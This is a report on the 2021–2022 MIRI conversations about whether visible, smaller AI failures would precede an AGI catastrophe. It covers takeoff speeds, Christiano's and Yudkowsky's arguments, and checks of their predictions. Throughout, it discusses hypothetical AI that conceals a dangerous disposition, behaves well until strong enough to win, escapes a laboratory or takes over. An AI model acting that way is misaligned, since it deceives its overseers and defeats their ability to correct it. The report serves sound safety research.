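# Would smaller AI failures come before a catastrophe? The 2021–2022 MIRI conversations

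## The conversations, the participants and the question

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chat transcripts in which about a dozen researchers debated the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can learn and do roughly the range of tasks humans can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, opened several channels on the chat service Discord, invited people from other organisations to argue there, and published the transcripts. The exchanges took place between 5 September and 27 November 2021. MIRI lists twelve transcripts in its index, with a few companion essays.

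MIRI (2021) posted the log on "takeoff speeds" on 22 November, while another conversation was still going on, and had released the final four by 28 February 2022. A public question session on the forum LessWrong followed on 2 March. According to the announcement, *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022), the participating researchers spoke for themselves, not their employers.

The participants repeatedly discuss whether smaller, visible failures would come before an AI catastrophe and whether those failures would do any good, though none of the logs is devoted to the question.

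### What kind of record this is

MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages to put replies next to what they answer, and removed the names of people who did not want to appear. Otherwise the logs are complete. They also contain comments that participants added weeks later, running summaries that Richard Ngo and Nate Soares wrote in shared documents, and, in the last log, some emails. Participants drop points halfway or answer questions an hour later.

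Eliezer Yudkowsky, who takes part in all of the logs, added two warnings about this on 6 November. The first was that some of his answers in the first conversation look evasive, because he had come with guesses about where the disagreement lay while Ngo had come with questions. The second was that readers should not summarise him with phrases like "Eliezer's main reply is" or "the key point is", and should write "Eliezer replied that" instead. He explained that his arguments depend heavily on what the other person doubts, and that a claim about his "main" argument is a guess about his state of mind, often a wrong one. The length of an argument in a log is therefore poor evidence of how much weight he puts on it.

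### The participants

The series page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists the employers of six participants: Yudkowsky, Christiano, Ngo, Shah, Cotra and Shulman.

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI, a co-founder of the institute.
- Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, who moderated the first conversations.
- Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, who edited and posted the series, as Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations* records.
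- Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research group that he had founded that year.
- Richard Ngo, at OpenAI by the time the logs came out.
- Rohin Shah, DeepMind.
- Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where she wrote a much-discussed forecast of when AGI might arrive.
- Holden Karnofsky, co-head of Open Philanthropy.
- Carl Shulman, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford.
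- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a funder of research on existential risk.
- Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher who later founded METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

Nine of the twelve logs carry most of what bears on precursor failures. The dates are those of the conversations themselves.

| Log | Held in 2021 | Matter that bears on the question |
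|---|---|---|
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty | 5–12 September | Why an AI strong enough to secure the world would be hard to align |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains | 14 September | Whether governments would respond competently |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds" | 14–15 September | Whether weaker AI changes the world before AGI |
| Soares, Tallinn and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition | 18–20 September | How an AI might behave well until it can win |
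| Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 20–21 September | What each view predicts for the coming years |
| More Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 22–24 September | Whether early prototypes have little impact |
| Ngo's view on alignment difficulty | 25 September | Narrow AI in science; coordination between the US and China |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence | 19 October – 27 November | Near-term predictions; what human evolution implies |
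| Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures | 6–14 November | Why alignment may carry over to new situations less well than ability does |

### The terms of the debate

Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers meant it to have. A misaligned AI pursues others.

Takeoff is the passage from AI of modest effect to AI far beyond human ability. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an introductory course, separates takeoff speed from timelines, which concern how long it will be until advanced AI arrives. A person can expect a slow takeoff that begins next year, or a fast one in 2070. Christiano gave the slow version a measurable form: world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In the fast version, a small group makes a breakthrough with little or no such growth beforehand. The participants also used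 "soft" and "hard" for slow and fast. The disagreement was one of degree, since Christiano, the leading defender of the slow view, still put about one chance in three on a fast takeoff, as Scott Alexander (2022) reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

One reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. The participants call its explosive form "foom", a word from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual progress.

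A pivotal act is Yudkowsky's term for an action strong enough to stop anyone from later destroying the world with AI. On 5 September he told Ngo why he thought somebody would have to perform one. Once AGI exists and can be scaled to dangerous levels, he said, only a few actors will have it for, at best, three months to two years. After that too many will have it, and one of them will scale it too far. His stock example of a pivotal act was using an AGI to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the chip developers use to train AI. He said he didn't intend to do this and was using the example in place of another act that he did not name. If he was right about the timing, a warning that came only after the first AGI would leave at most three months to two years to act on it.

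A precursor failure is a visible AI failure that is smaller than a catastrophe, comes before one and has a related cause. A warning shot is a precursor failure striking enough that it could be expected to make people change course. Both definitions require a related cause. For example, the crash of a self-driving car that mistook a lorry for the sky is a visible AI failure, but it may provide no evidence about whether a more capable system would deceive its operators.

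A "fire alarm", unlike either of these, is an event that shows people that AGI is near, whether or not anything goes wrong. The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as the typical warning shot. Its typical fire alarm is an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided that people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after.

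### The AI of 2021

The speakers based their arguments on the AI systems that existed at the time, a year before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continues whatever text a user gives it, and this one skill let it translate, answer questions and do some simple reasoning. Codex, released in August 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, had built AlphaFold 2, which predicts the folded shapes of proteins, and MuZero, which learned Go, chess and Atari video games without being given the rules.

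Ngo and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from GPT-3. Ngo took it as some evidence that an AI can reason about many subjects without being much of an agent, that is, without pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was an interaction between a great many memorised shallow patterns, very unlike the way natural selection built humans, and that he suspected adding more layers to such models would not on its own produce AGI. This matters for precursor failures because, if the AI of the day is a different sort of thing from the AI that would be dangerous, it may also fail in different ways.

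### Three earlier texts

MIRI's background reading list for the series included Yudkowsky's (2017) *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who feigned calm responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought people are more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out.

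Yudkowsky expected ambiguous signs before AGI, but none that everyone would recognise as an alarm. When the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine can play chess without general techniques, and a sceptic can say something similar about nearly any later milestone. He took DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo more seriously because its methods looked more general, but he did not claim to know that it was a sign of AGI within ten years, and he said nobody else knew either. Even insiders misjudge how close a breakthrough is. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that it was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky gave substantial probability to outsiders seeing little until the end,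 as they had seen little of the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima.

Wright and Fermi are two cases picked in hindsight. They show that people at the front of a field can miss what is about to happen, but not how often they do. A commenter under the essay explained fire alarms differently, saying they work because schools drill children to obey them. If so, a society could choose a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone in advance and train itself to respond. But *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as milestones that people once proposed and AI has since reached, without wide agreement that AGI was close.

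Most of the essay is about signs of progress. The part about failures presents what Yudkowsky called the law of continued failure. His example was a country that protects each bank account with only a nine-digit number. He argued that it would not start acting sensibly after a disaster exposed a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to respond well to that shock would have been able to avoid the mistake. He granted that hope is reasonable for institutions that already do most things right and fail in one or two steps, but he did not think the institutions dealing with AI were like that.

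In *Takeoff speeds*, published on 24 February 2018, Christiano (2018) argued the opposing view, that takeoff would be slow. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing and so will usually come first. The direct debate between the two men began on 14 September 2021 with Yudkowsky's written comments on this post.

Christiano expected visible failures more than anyone else in the debate, but in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) he had already imagined people noticing and patching early AI failures and still ending in catastrophe. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the objective developers train an AI on is the one they really want. The story was not his forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse; he placed it at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each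 count.

### Four steps from a failure to safety

"Would there be warning shots?" runs several disagreements together. Two people can both expect alarming incidents in the years before AGI and still disagree completely about whether those incidents would save anyone. For a precursor failure to protect people, four things have to be true:

1. A weaker system already has the dangerous trait.
2. That system fails visibly, instead of behaving well until it is strong enough to win.
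3. Developers can find the cause and fix it, and the fix still works on stronger systems.
4. The companies and governments that could act on the failure do so in time.

This report divides the question this way to sort arguments scattered over three months of chat. No participant set the question out like this.

The benefit is lost if any of the four steps fails. If the first fails, there is nothing to see, and if the second fails, the trait is present but hidden. If the third fails, developers remove a symptom and are reassured. If the fourth fails, one laboratory understands the problem while its competitors carry on as before. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

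That figure is for a single failure, and there may be many. Repeated failures help a lot if each is a new chance to learn, but much less if the same obstacle prevents learning every time. This could happen because the systems that most need correcting are also the best at hiding, or because the institutions that ignored the first incident are still in charge when later ones occur. Some of the disagreement between the optimists and the pessimists in the logs comes from which of these cases they had in mind.

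Ngo came closest to relying on the whole chain. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* includes a reader's summary of his position, which is roughly this: AI takes over more and more tasks well before AGI, this produces compelling cases of misalignment, the cases convince governments, and the United States and China then halt progress outside a joint project. The reader admits to reading between the lines. Soares, the moderator, had raised the start of the chain on 14 September, when he asked whether there would be a longish period of "pre-scary" AI from which people could learn how to align the scary kind. According to Issawiki, Ngo seemed to think such a period likely, and Yudkowsky would have been surprised to see one.

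## Would weaker AI systems show smaller versions of the danger first?

Soares's question about a period of "pre-scary" AI was about the first of the four steps. If a weak system already has the trait that will make a strong one dangerous, people at least have something to notice. Christiano had the most developed reason to expect such systems, although he had worked it out to argue that takeoff would be slow.

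### Christiano's case for continuity

Christiano argued in his 2018 essay that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. This argument requires that many people want the technology and that the worse version be nearly as valuable. He thought AI would meet both conditions, so a very powerful AI should come before an incredibly powerful one.

Investors' behaviour strengthens this argument. Suppose a company can raise a given sum to train an AGI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, somebody would almost certainly have found it worth raising half that sum for a system that could "merely radically transform the world", because the owner would then enjoy six months of enormous profits. The earlier system would not exist only if everyone had passed up those profits. In the chats, he broke the argument into two beliefs: making anything valuable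 generally takes a lot of work, and more people are already doing that work when the returns are bigger. He did expect sudden leaps in small fields that few people cared about, but expected fewer in AI as it grew into a large industry.

On 14 September 2021 he applied the argument to foom, in which AI improves AI explosively. He told Yudkowsky that if the world-ending prototype could foom in a day, then a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom". A week later he guessed that the time an AI would need to foom might halve each year. At that rate, getting from a month to a day would take about five years, since five halvings cut 30 days to roughly one (this report's arithmetic). Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but not that it would clearly come more than two years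 before.

None of this guarantees that a harmless smaller version would come first. In Christiano's picture, the month-long foom is the event itself, though it comes earlier and runs slower than the one Yudkowsky feared. Any warnings would have to come from the systems that led up to it or from failures while it was under way.

Christiano also named circumstances in which his argument would fail. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day changed their minds. His view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from a total of $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. In both cases, intermediate systems would be possible, but nobody would have spent time building and using them. A long halt that ended abruptly could therefore prevent some of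 the small failures that optimists are counting on.

### World output as a measure

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, is demanding. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. During the chat Christiano put actual growth at 3–4% a year, which doubles output in about twenty years. His test thus requires civilisation to survive several years in which the world economy grows around five times as fast as it did in 2021.

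Yudkowsky said that caring about GDP felt "pretty alien" to him. He expected growth to continue at about 5% a year until everyone died within seconds. He thought the need for permission limits the economy more than a lack of technology does. People can already design a vaccine in a day, but then spend years getting permission to sell it. He said a company about to end the world could probably build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved it.

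Christiano answered that better AI could produce more factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, among other things. He thought some governments would refuse to build them, but that it was unlikely all would. By the end of the evening, he understood that Yudkowsky expected an AI to end the world out of nowhere but did not expect AI products to earn fortunes that way. This made it hard for the two to word a bet.

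The GDP test is relevant to precursor failures because it indicates how widely AI is used. An AI that raises growth to 19% has to be working in many firms under many operators, where a bad disposition has far more chances to show than in a prototype that nobody may legally sell. But growth is a crude indicator of use, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could misbehave in public every day and barely change world output. The world could therefore fail Christiano's test and still see plenty of failures.

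### Similar technology, different effects

Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful system would have some predecessor, but he called it a "massively invalid reasoning step" to infer a similar effect from a similar technology. An AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights might have less than 95% of its successor's ability, and 95% of the technology might not bring even 10% of the impact. He asked for an example of a company that anticipated 95% of what Jeff Bezos thought of and is worth a tenth as much as Amazon today, or of a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth as many transactions. He said these were cases where the premise holds and the conclusion fails, and that his whole outlook did not depend on any one of them.

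The Amazon and Bitcoin examples are weak evidence, because nobody knows how to measure 95% of a founder's ideas. Yudkowsky put more work into the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. A chimpanzee has at least 95% of the human "brain tech", he said, but nothing like 10% of the human impact on the environment. No chimpanzees have spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could later build nuclear plants.

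Christiano had anticipated this in the essay. He argued that natural selection favoured reproduction rather than usefulness, and a quantity that nobody is optimising can change abruptly as a by-product of something else. AI developers will optimise for usefulness directly, so it should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that this difference might make AI progress steadier but doesn't guarantee it. Evolution got from a chimpanzee-like ancestor to humans by adding fairly few genes, so he argued that some small changes to a mind's design bring many abilities at once, and a developer could come across one.

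Carl Shulman doubted that the human case shows a fundamental change in the brain's "software". He thought the human case might be explained by larger brains and gradually stronger selection for thinking, communication and culture. He also thought that a huge algorithmic leap just as AI began to speed up its own development would be a "separate, additional miracle".

The chimpanzee case shows that a small difference in design can make an enormous difference in effects. It is much weaker evidence about precursor failures, because it compares impact, while the first step concerns traits. Chimpanzees make tools, deceive their rivals and kill members of neighbouring groups. An observer of primates millions of years ago would have seen small versions of several human traits that later proved dangerous to other species. But the observer would have needed a reason to single out those traits from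 everything else apes do, and might well have judged the apes harmless.

The participants also discussed the Wright brothers. Yudkowsky pointed out that the brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. On 24 September, Ajeya Cotra explained that Yudkowsky was comparing the first flight at Kitty Hawk to the arrival of AGI, while Christiano was comparing it to something like AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. In Christiano's version, everything since AlexNet corresponds to the decades of investment that led from a feeble aeroplane to an airline industry.

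Both men are right about the aeroplane. Powered flight arrived all at once but took decades to change travel. If an AI catastrophe required wide use, people would have lived with the technology for years before it could do its worst. That slow spread would give no protection if the ability and a single copy of the program were enough. Rob Bensinger said that how weak a first prototype is depends on how the technology physically works, so the weakness of the first aeroplane is a poor guide to the first AGI.

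### AlphaGo and the neglected corner of a rich field

Christiano gave figures for only one case, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Go programs had improved by about one "stone" of playing strength a year from 1980 to 2015. An early version of AlphaGo was about four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years before, which is roughly on trend, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to its greater use of computing power. AlphaZero, its successor, then gained around eight more stones. Christiano first called the result five or six years ahead of schedule, but later revised this to about ten years and admitted that ten "is just a lot bigger than 5".

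Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had gone looking for a unit that made past progress look smooth. He thought that going from strong amateur to the top professional rank in four years was a huge leap by any measure. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He said the jump happened because hardly anyone had invested in Go, so a large laboratory could quickly overtake what individual programmers had done.

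Earlier neglect seems the best explanation of the jump in Go, but it is reassuring only if no part of AI research is still as neglected as Go was. If a similar jump happened with a dangerous ability, ten years of expected progress would arrive at once, and the weaker systems that might have failed during those years would never be built.

Yudkowsky thought trillions of dollars could flow into AI while the system that ends the world comes from a small project outside the main areas of investment. In a note to himself early on 15 September, he wrote that the world is full of unprecedented prototypes developed in the midst of big fields, because the best thing to invest in was not the "competitively explored center". For example, billions of dollars were going into better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was trying to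 build that kind of program. That afternoon he wrote that the first path to AGI could instead lie where most of the investment was going, though this sounded less like the history of technology he knew. He thought everybody would die in that case too.

Christiano answered later, in the comments under the log. He argued that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and needs work to catch up. In a small field nobody notices until it is ahead, but in a large field people notice and invest well before then, as he thought they had with solar power, digital computers and deep learning. A commenter objected that an AI technology might become risky before it was mature enough to sell. Turning software into a product takes a lot of work on interfaces and integration with other programs, and an out-of-control system needs none of that work. This is a good objection, because Christiano's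 examples of new approaches catching up are mostly products, and people who waited for a product might notice the danger too late.

### What the historical record supports

The log on technology forecasting and gradualism, which MIRI dates to between 23 September and 2 October, is largely an argument about how much anyone can learn about AI from other technologies. Part of the background was a survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. They searched 38 historical trends for points where progress jumped many years ahead, and found ten events that produced large and robust jumps. They had deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so ten in 38 doesn't show how common such jumps are in general. Nuño Sempere tried to estimate the general rate in a comment and got 24%.

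Two of the ten show how different such jumps can be. In the First World War the Germans built the Paris Gun, which fired shells more than 40 kilometres up, six times the previous record for the height of any man-made object. Its builders had pushed hard on a quantity that hardly mattered, and the gun had little military value. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a jump in the time needed to cross the ocean. Aeroplanes had been improving for years before they could make the crossing, so the first one with enough range was already much faster than any ship. AlexNet is not on the list, though people often cite it as a sudden leap.

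The Atlantic flight is the more worrying pattern for AI. Someone who tracked only crossing times would have had no warning of it, even though it could have been predicted years ahead from aeroplane ranges.

Bensinger thought that we can learn almost nothing about AGI from surveys like this one. He argued that if a visitor in 1800 had announced that new physics would one day make it possible to build bombs that could destroy cities, nobody could have worked out the power of those bombs from the past lengths of bridges and sizes of ships. Some rough physics would have been far more useful. He also argued that the relevant comparison for AGI is human intelligence, which has already allowed one species to take over the world.

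Rohin Shah agreed that entirely new physics would be a good reason to set the historical record aside, but he saw nothing comparable in AI because he had no reason to think the brain was a different kind of thing from a neural network. He started from about a 5% chance of a jump at the human level. This was lower than Sempere's 24%, partly because the field was sixty years old and researchers had probably found the easy improvements, and partly because a jump at one particular point is less likely than a jump at any point. If Holden Karnofsky gave a jump like Yudkowsky's more than a 5% chance because nobody could rule it out, he did not see how to avoid giving the same chance to every start-up with a plausible story about revolutionising its industry.

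Shah's 5% estimate depends heavily on his belief that AGI will be ordinary AI made larger. The survey cannot show that this belief is correct, and someone who rejects it has little reason to accept the estimate.

Nuclear weapons are a good example of a jump, and Christiano accepted them as one. He called them the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI, and noted that the country that built the first bomb was already responsible for about a third of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky's argument from Steve Jobs is weaker. He said that a believer in gradual progress should expect Apple to have found somebody 90% as good as Jobs to replace him, and that Apple had failed despite having almost unlimited money. When Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky gave his memory of a conversation. Shulman showed that ordinary statistics could explain the failure, because people who are near the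 top on several only partly related traits are extremely rare, even among billions. The way talent is spread across individuals is weak evidence about whether one version of a technology follows closely on another.

### Thresholds and speed

Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that feedback loops don't work like that, and compared a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 with one of 1.001. The factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces in the next generation. Yudkowsky gave no calculation, so the one that follows is this report's own.

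If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, the next generation has 999 neutrons, the one after that about 998, and so on. The reaction dies out, and the total over all generations is 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.999), or one million, a thousand times the starting number. If the factor is a fifth of one per cent higher, at 1.001, the reaction doesn't die out. After 10,000 generations the population is about 22,000 times its starting size and still growing.

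Measurements below the threshold can still give a warning, however. At a factor of 0.9 the total is 10 times the starting population, at 0.99 it is 100 times, and at 0.999 it is 1,000 times. A physicist who knows the formula and measures these totals can work out where the runaway will begin without going there. No small explosion comes first to warn everyone else. If AI behaves like this, the warning signs will be measurements that only people who already have roughly the right theory can interpret. Yudkowsky and Christiano did not share a theory, and could not even agree that the speed of AI progress was measurable.

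The calculation also leaves out how long a generation lasts, which was central to Christiano's reply. He argued that AI will take over from human researchers when it makes progress about as fast as they do. He saw no reason for this to wait until AI can double its ability every ten seconds, when it could happen once doubling takes a year. He even said that GPT-3 would foom with very little engineering effort, only much more slowly than humanity did, and that its computers would probably break down first. On this view, the important moment comes after the first self-sustaining loop, when the loop starts making progress faster than civilisation does.

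Smooth growth can still be very quick. Christiano described a world in which AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after perhaps six months, then again after three. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 24 months in total (this report's arithmetic).

| Research speed, compared with the start | Months elapsed | Months left before the series ends |
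|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 24 |
| 2× | 12 | 12 |
| 4× | 18 | 6 |
| 8× | 21 | 3 |
| 16× | 22.5 | 1.5 |

The table is not a forecast, because real research would run into physical limits before the end. But progress in the table has no jumps, and a failure that first appears in systems built when research runs at eight times its old speed still leaves three months to respond. Six months at double speed, or three months at four times the speed, produce as much research as the first twelve. If safety research speeds up along with everything else, each doubling therefore comes with as much of it as before, but parliaments and courts do not get this benefit.

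### Capable systems with weaker goals

Ngo had a different reason to expect a long period of manageable AI. In the first conversation, on 5 September, he suggested that developers might build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it. An AI trained mainly to make predictions would lack many of the mental processes that people use to get what they want. He also imagined an AI trained to prove mathematical theorems, perhaps on problems set by another AI, which could become far better than any human at it without caring about anything outside mathematics. In his view, humans pursue goals in the world because evolution selected them for survival and rewarded them for things rather like taking over the tribe. He therefore expected a wide range of systems between those of the time and those that would decide to take over the world,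 and he hoped to use these intermediate systems to help solve alignment.

Yudkowsky agreed with some of this. He accepted Ngo's points about how human evolution differed from the training of AI. He said that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world if Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more worried about an AI at the level of Einstein. He normally considers the gap between those two levels tiny, but said this was one of the rare cases where it made a structural difference. He also agreed that a shallow system with an enormous memory for patterns of proof might settle a famous open conjecture without thinking deeply about mathematics.

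He denied that such a system could do much towards solving alignment. He compared the idea to training a car to drive only when painted red, when whatever the system learns about driving red cars will also let it drive blue ones, whether or not its developers want that. He thought that the patterns behind deep scientific reasoning overlap with those behind getting one's way in the world, and that anybody who does not know what the two have in common will overestimate how far scientific ability can be developed without the other. He admitted that he had never had much luck explaining what they have in common, so readers have to take much of this argument on trust.

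Ngo's systems would help with the third step more than with the first. An AI that has no goals in the world cannot show a small version of pursuing the wrong goal. A theorem-prover fails by producing bad proofs, which don't show what a goal-directed successor would do with its abilities. The wide range of systems Ngo describes would produce precursor failures only if goal-directedness increased gradually across it, so that some systems pursued goals weakly and clumsily before any pursued them well. Otherwise, a period without such failures would be followed by a new kind of danger. Ngo's hope that governments would see compelling cases of misalignment before AGI depends on that gradual increase.

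### From smooth capability to gradual harm

Even if Christiano is right that AI capabilities will grow gradually, it does not follow that harm will too, and he did not claim that it would. In the comments, a reader gave the example of a particle collider that could destroy the world, which nobody would call safe just because it cost too small a share of world output. Christiano replied that he was predicting relatively continuous and predictable growth in what AI systems can do, "not that AI isn't risky or even that risk will emerge gradually".

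Steady progress on single steps can turn a nearly impossible project into a likely success. Suppose that a harmful project takes twenty steps in a row and fails if any one of them fails. An AI that manages each step 80% of the time completes the project about once in 87 attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, at 95% about 36%, and at 99% about 82% (this report's figures, assuming that the steps are independent). But there would also be dozens of failed attempts for every early success, and people could learn from these precursor failures, though they will see them only if weak systems make the attempt.

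Yudkowsky's example of abrupt harm was the attack of 11 September 2001. He wrote that there need not have been an earlier attack in which somebody flew a small plane into a building and killed 100 people, although one "would not surprise me at all". The newspapers had not carried a story a tenth as large a year before. But there had been a smaller attack on the same target in 1993, when a lorry bomb under the World Trade Center killed six people. It did not lead to measures that stopped the larger one. This fits better with Yudkowsky's other remark about the attacks, that even where a smaller event comes first, the world's response to the two can be completely different.

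He granted something similar about AI. He expected "some little AI" that understands part of its situation and avoids some of what its operators would object to, before one that understands its whole situation and plans to avoid all of it. So he, too, thought a weaker system would probably have the dangerous trait in a smaller form, but he expected its operators to be pleased with how well it was behaving.

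## What the two views predicted before a catastrophe

A decade without any serious AI accident would count against Christiano only if he had thought it less likely than Yudkowsky did. If both had given it a 60% chance, neither that decade nor one with serious accidents should move anyone towards either view. Early accidents can help decide between the two views only where the views differ about the years before a catastrophe. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the autumn of 2021 looking for such a difference.

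### The search for a disagreement

In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people who accepted this kind of argument were the sort whom AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had "caught flatfooted". Christiano objected the same evening that Yudkowsky kept claiming events had proved him right without having made forecasts that could have proved him wrong (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano thought GPT-3 was much closer to what he himself had expected. He offered to bet on any subject Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology.

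Yudkowsky answered that it was not enough for Christiano to say afterwards that GPT-3 hadn't surprised him. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, for having clearly predicted it. He suggested that Christiano write down his view of the next five years so that others could check it. He also explained why they had found so little to bet on. His own story, he wrote, looked a lot like "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's looked like smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. The two worlds "look the same until you are dead", as Alexander put it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Both men would forecast the next few years by extending the lines on existing graphs.

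Christiano still suspected that they disagreed about how often surprising things happen. He imagined a list of five events, each with a 20% chance according to Yudkowsky and a 5% chance according to himself. If none happened, that outcome would have been about 2.4 times as probable on Christiano's numbers as on Yudkowsky's (0.95⁵ ÷ 0.80⁵). This would be modest evidence, and they never made the list.

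They kept trying in the later chats. On 20 September, in the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked for a prediction of what a graph of chess programs' past strength would look like, and whether the arrival of neural networks would show up as a jump. When the three continued on 24 September, Cotra suggested picking a basket of performance measures and betting on how many would rise above their trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected that they wouldn't find a wording that worked. If he pointed to a trend that he thought supported his view, he expected Christiano to predict that the trend would continue. Yudkowsky also trusted benchmark trends to hold for at least one more step, partly because developers tune their systems to do well on benchmarks.

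The comments under Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion give a better reason for caring little about benchmarks. Matthew Barnett had plotted language models' results on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing how well a model predicts the next word. GPT-3 came out one or two years ahead of the trend, which he did not find very shocking. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody had been able to predict from such a graph what GPT-3 could do, such as learn new tasks from a few examples.

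Edouard Harris added that developers make models larger in a few big steps, so even if an ability improves smoothly with size, one model can be near the bottom of the curve and the next halfway up. He said this had happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic, and he feared that a dangerous ability could appear the same way, "with no detectable warning shot beforehand". This is a serious objection to relying on early warnings because it holds even if Christiano is right that abilities improve smoothly. Developers could reduce the problem if they chose to train and test models of intermediate sizes.

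### Money, machines and growth

Most of the discussion on 14–15 September was about products. The two men disagreed about several of them but didn't manage to formulate a bet. Some of what they said can still be compared with figures from 2026.

Codex, OpenAI's coding model, was a few weeks old at the time. Christiano thought it was still not useful and expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". He guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. But if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose something lightly regulated, like Codex or romantic chatbots.

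Ten million dollars in 2021, doubled five times, is $320 million in 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, cited one unnamed source in reporting an annualised revenue above $65 billion for Anthropic alone by the end of July. Anthropic sells more than coding help, but half of one per cent of that sum would exceed Christiano's figure, which was much too low. Yudkowsky gave no figure, but he had named coding tools as a likely place for a jump, so the result slightly favours him. A company's total revenue doesn't show whether its coding income grew smoothly, which is what they had wanted to bet on.

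Christiano's prediction about Nvidia has also done badly. Nvidia designs most of the GPUs used to train AI, and he believed it was selling them at a tenfold markup. He expected competitors to erode that markup, as Google was already doing with its own chips. He thought the cost of computing would therefore fall and Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had lost the same bet the year before, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. He said this made him like the bet even more for the next year.

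Data centres accounted for $89 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026). That makes it unlikely that Nvidia was losing its lead, though revenue doesn't measure markup or settle a bet on relative share prices. The result favours neither side, because Yudkowsky said he had no counterprediction.

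Christiano did much better at predicting spending. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent around $100 billion a year on computer hardware research and $10 billion on AI research, and he expected spending to reach trillions before the end. He used "things get crazy" to mean, among other things, Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He doubted that regulators would let AI earn enough to attract that much money, unless some product got around them as Bitcoin had.

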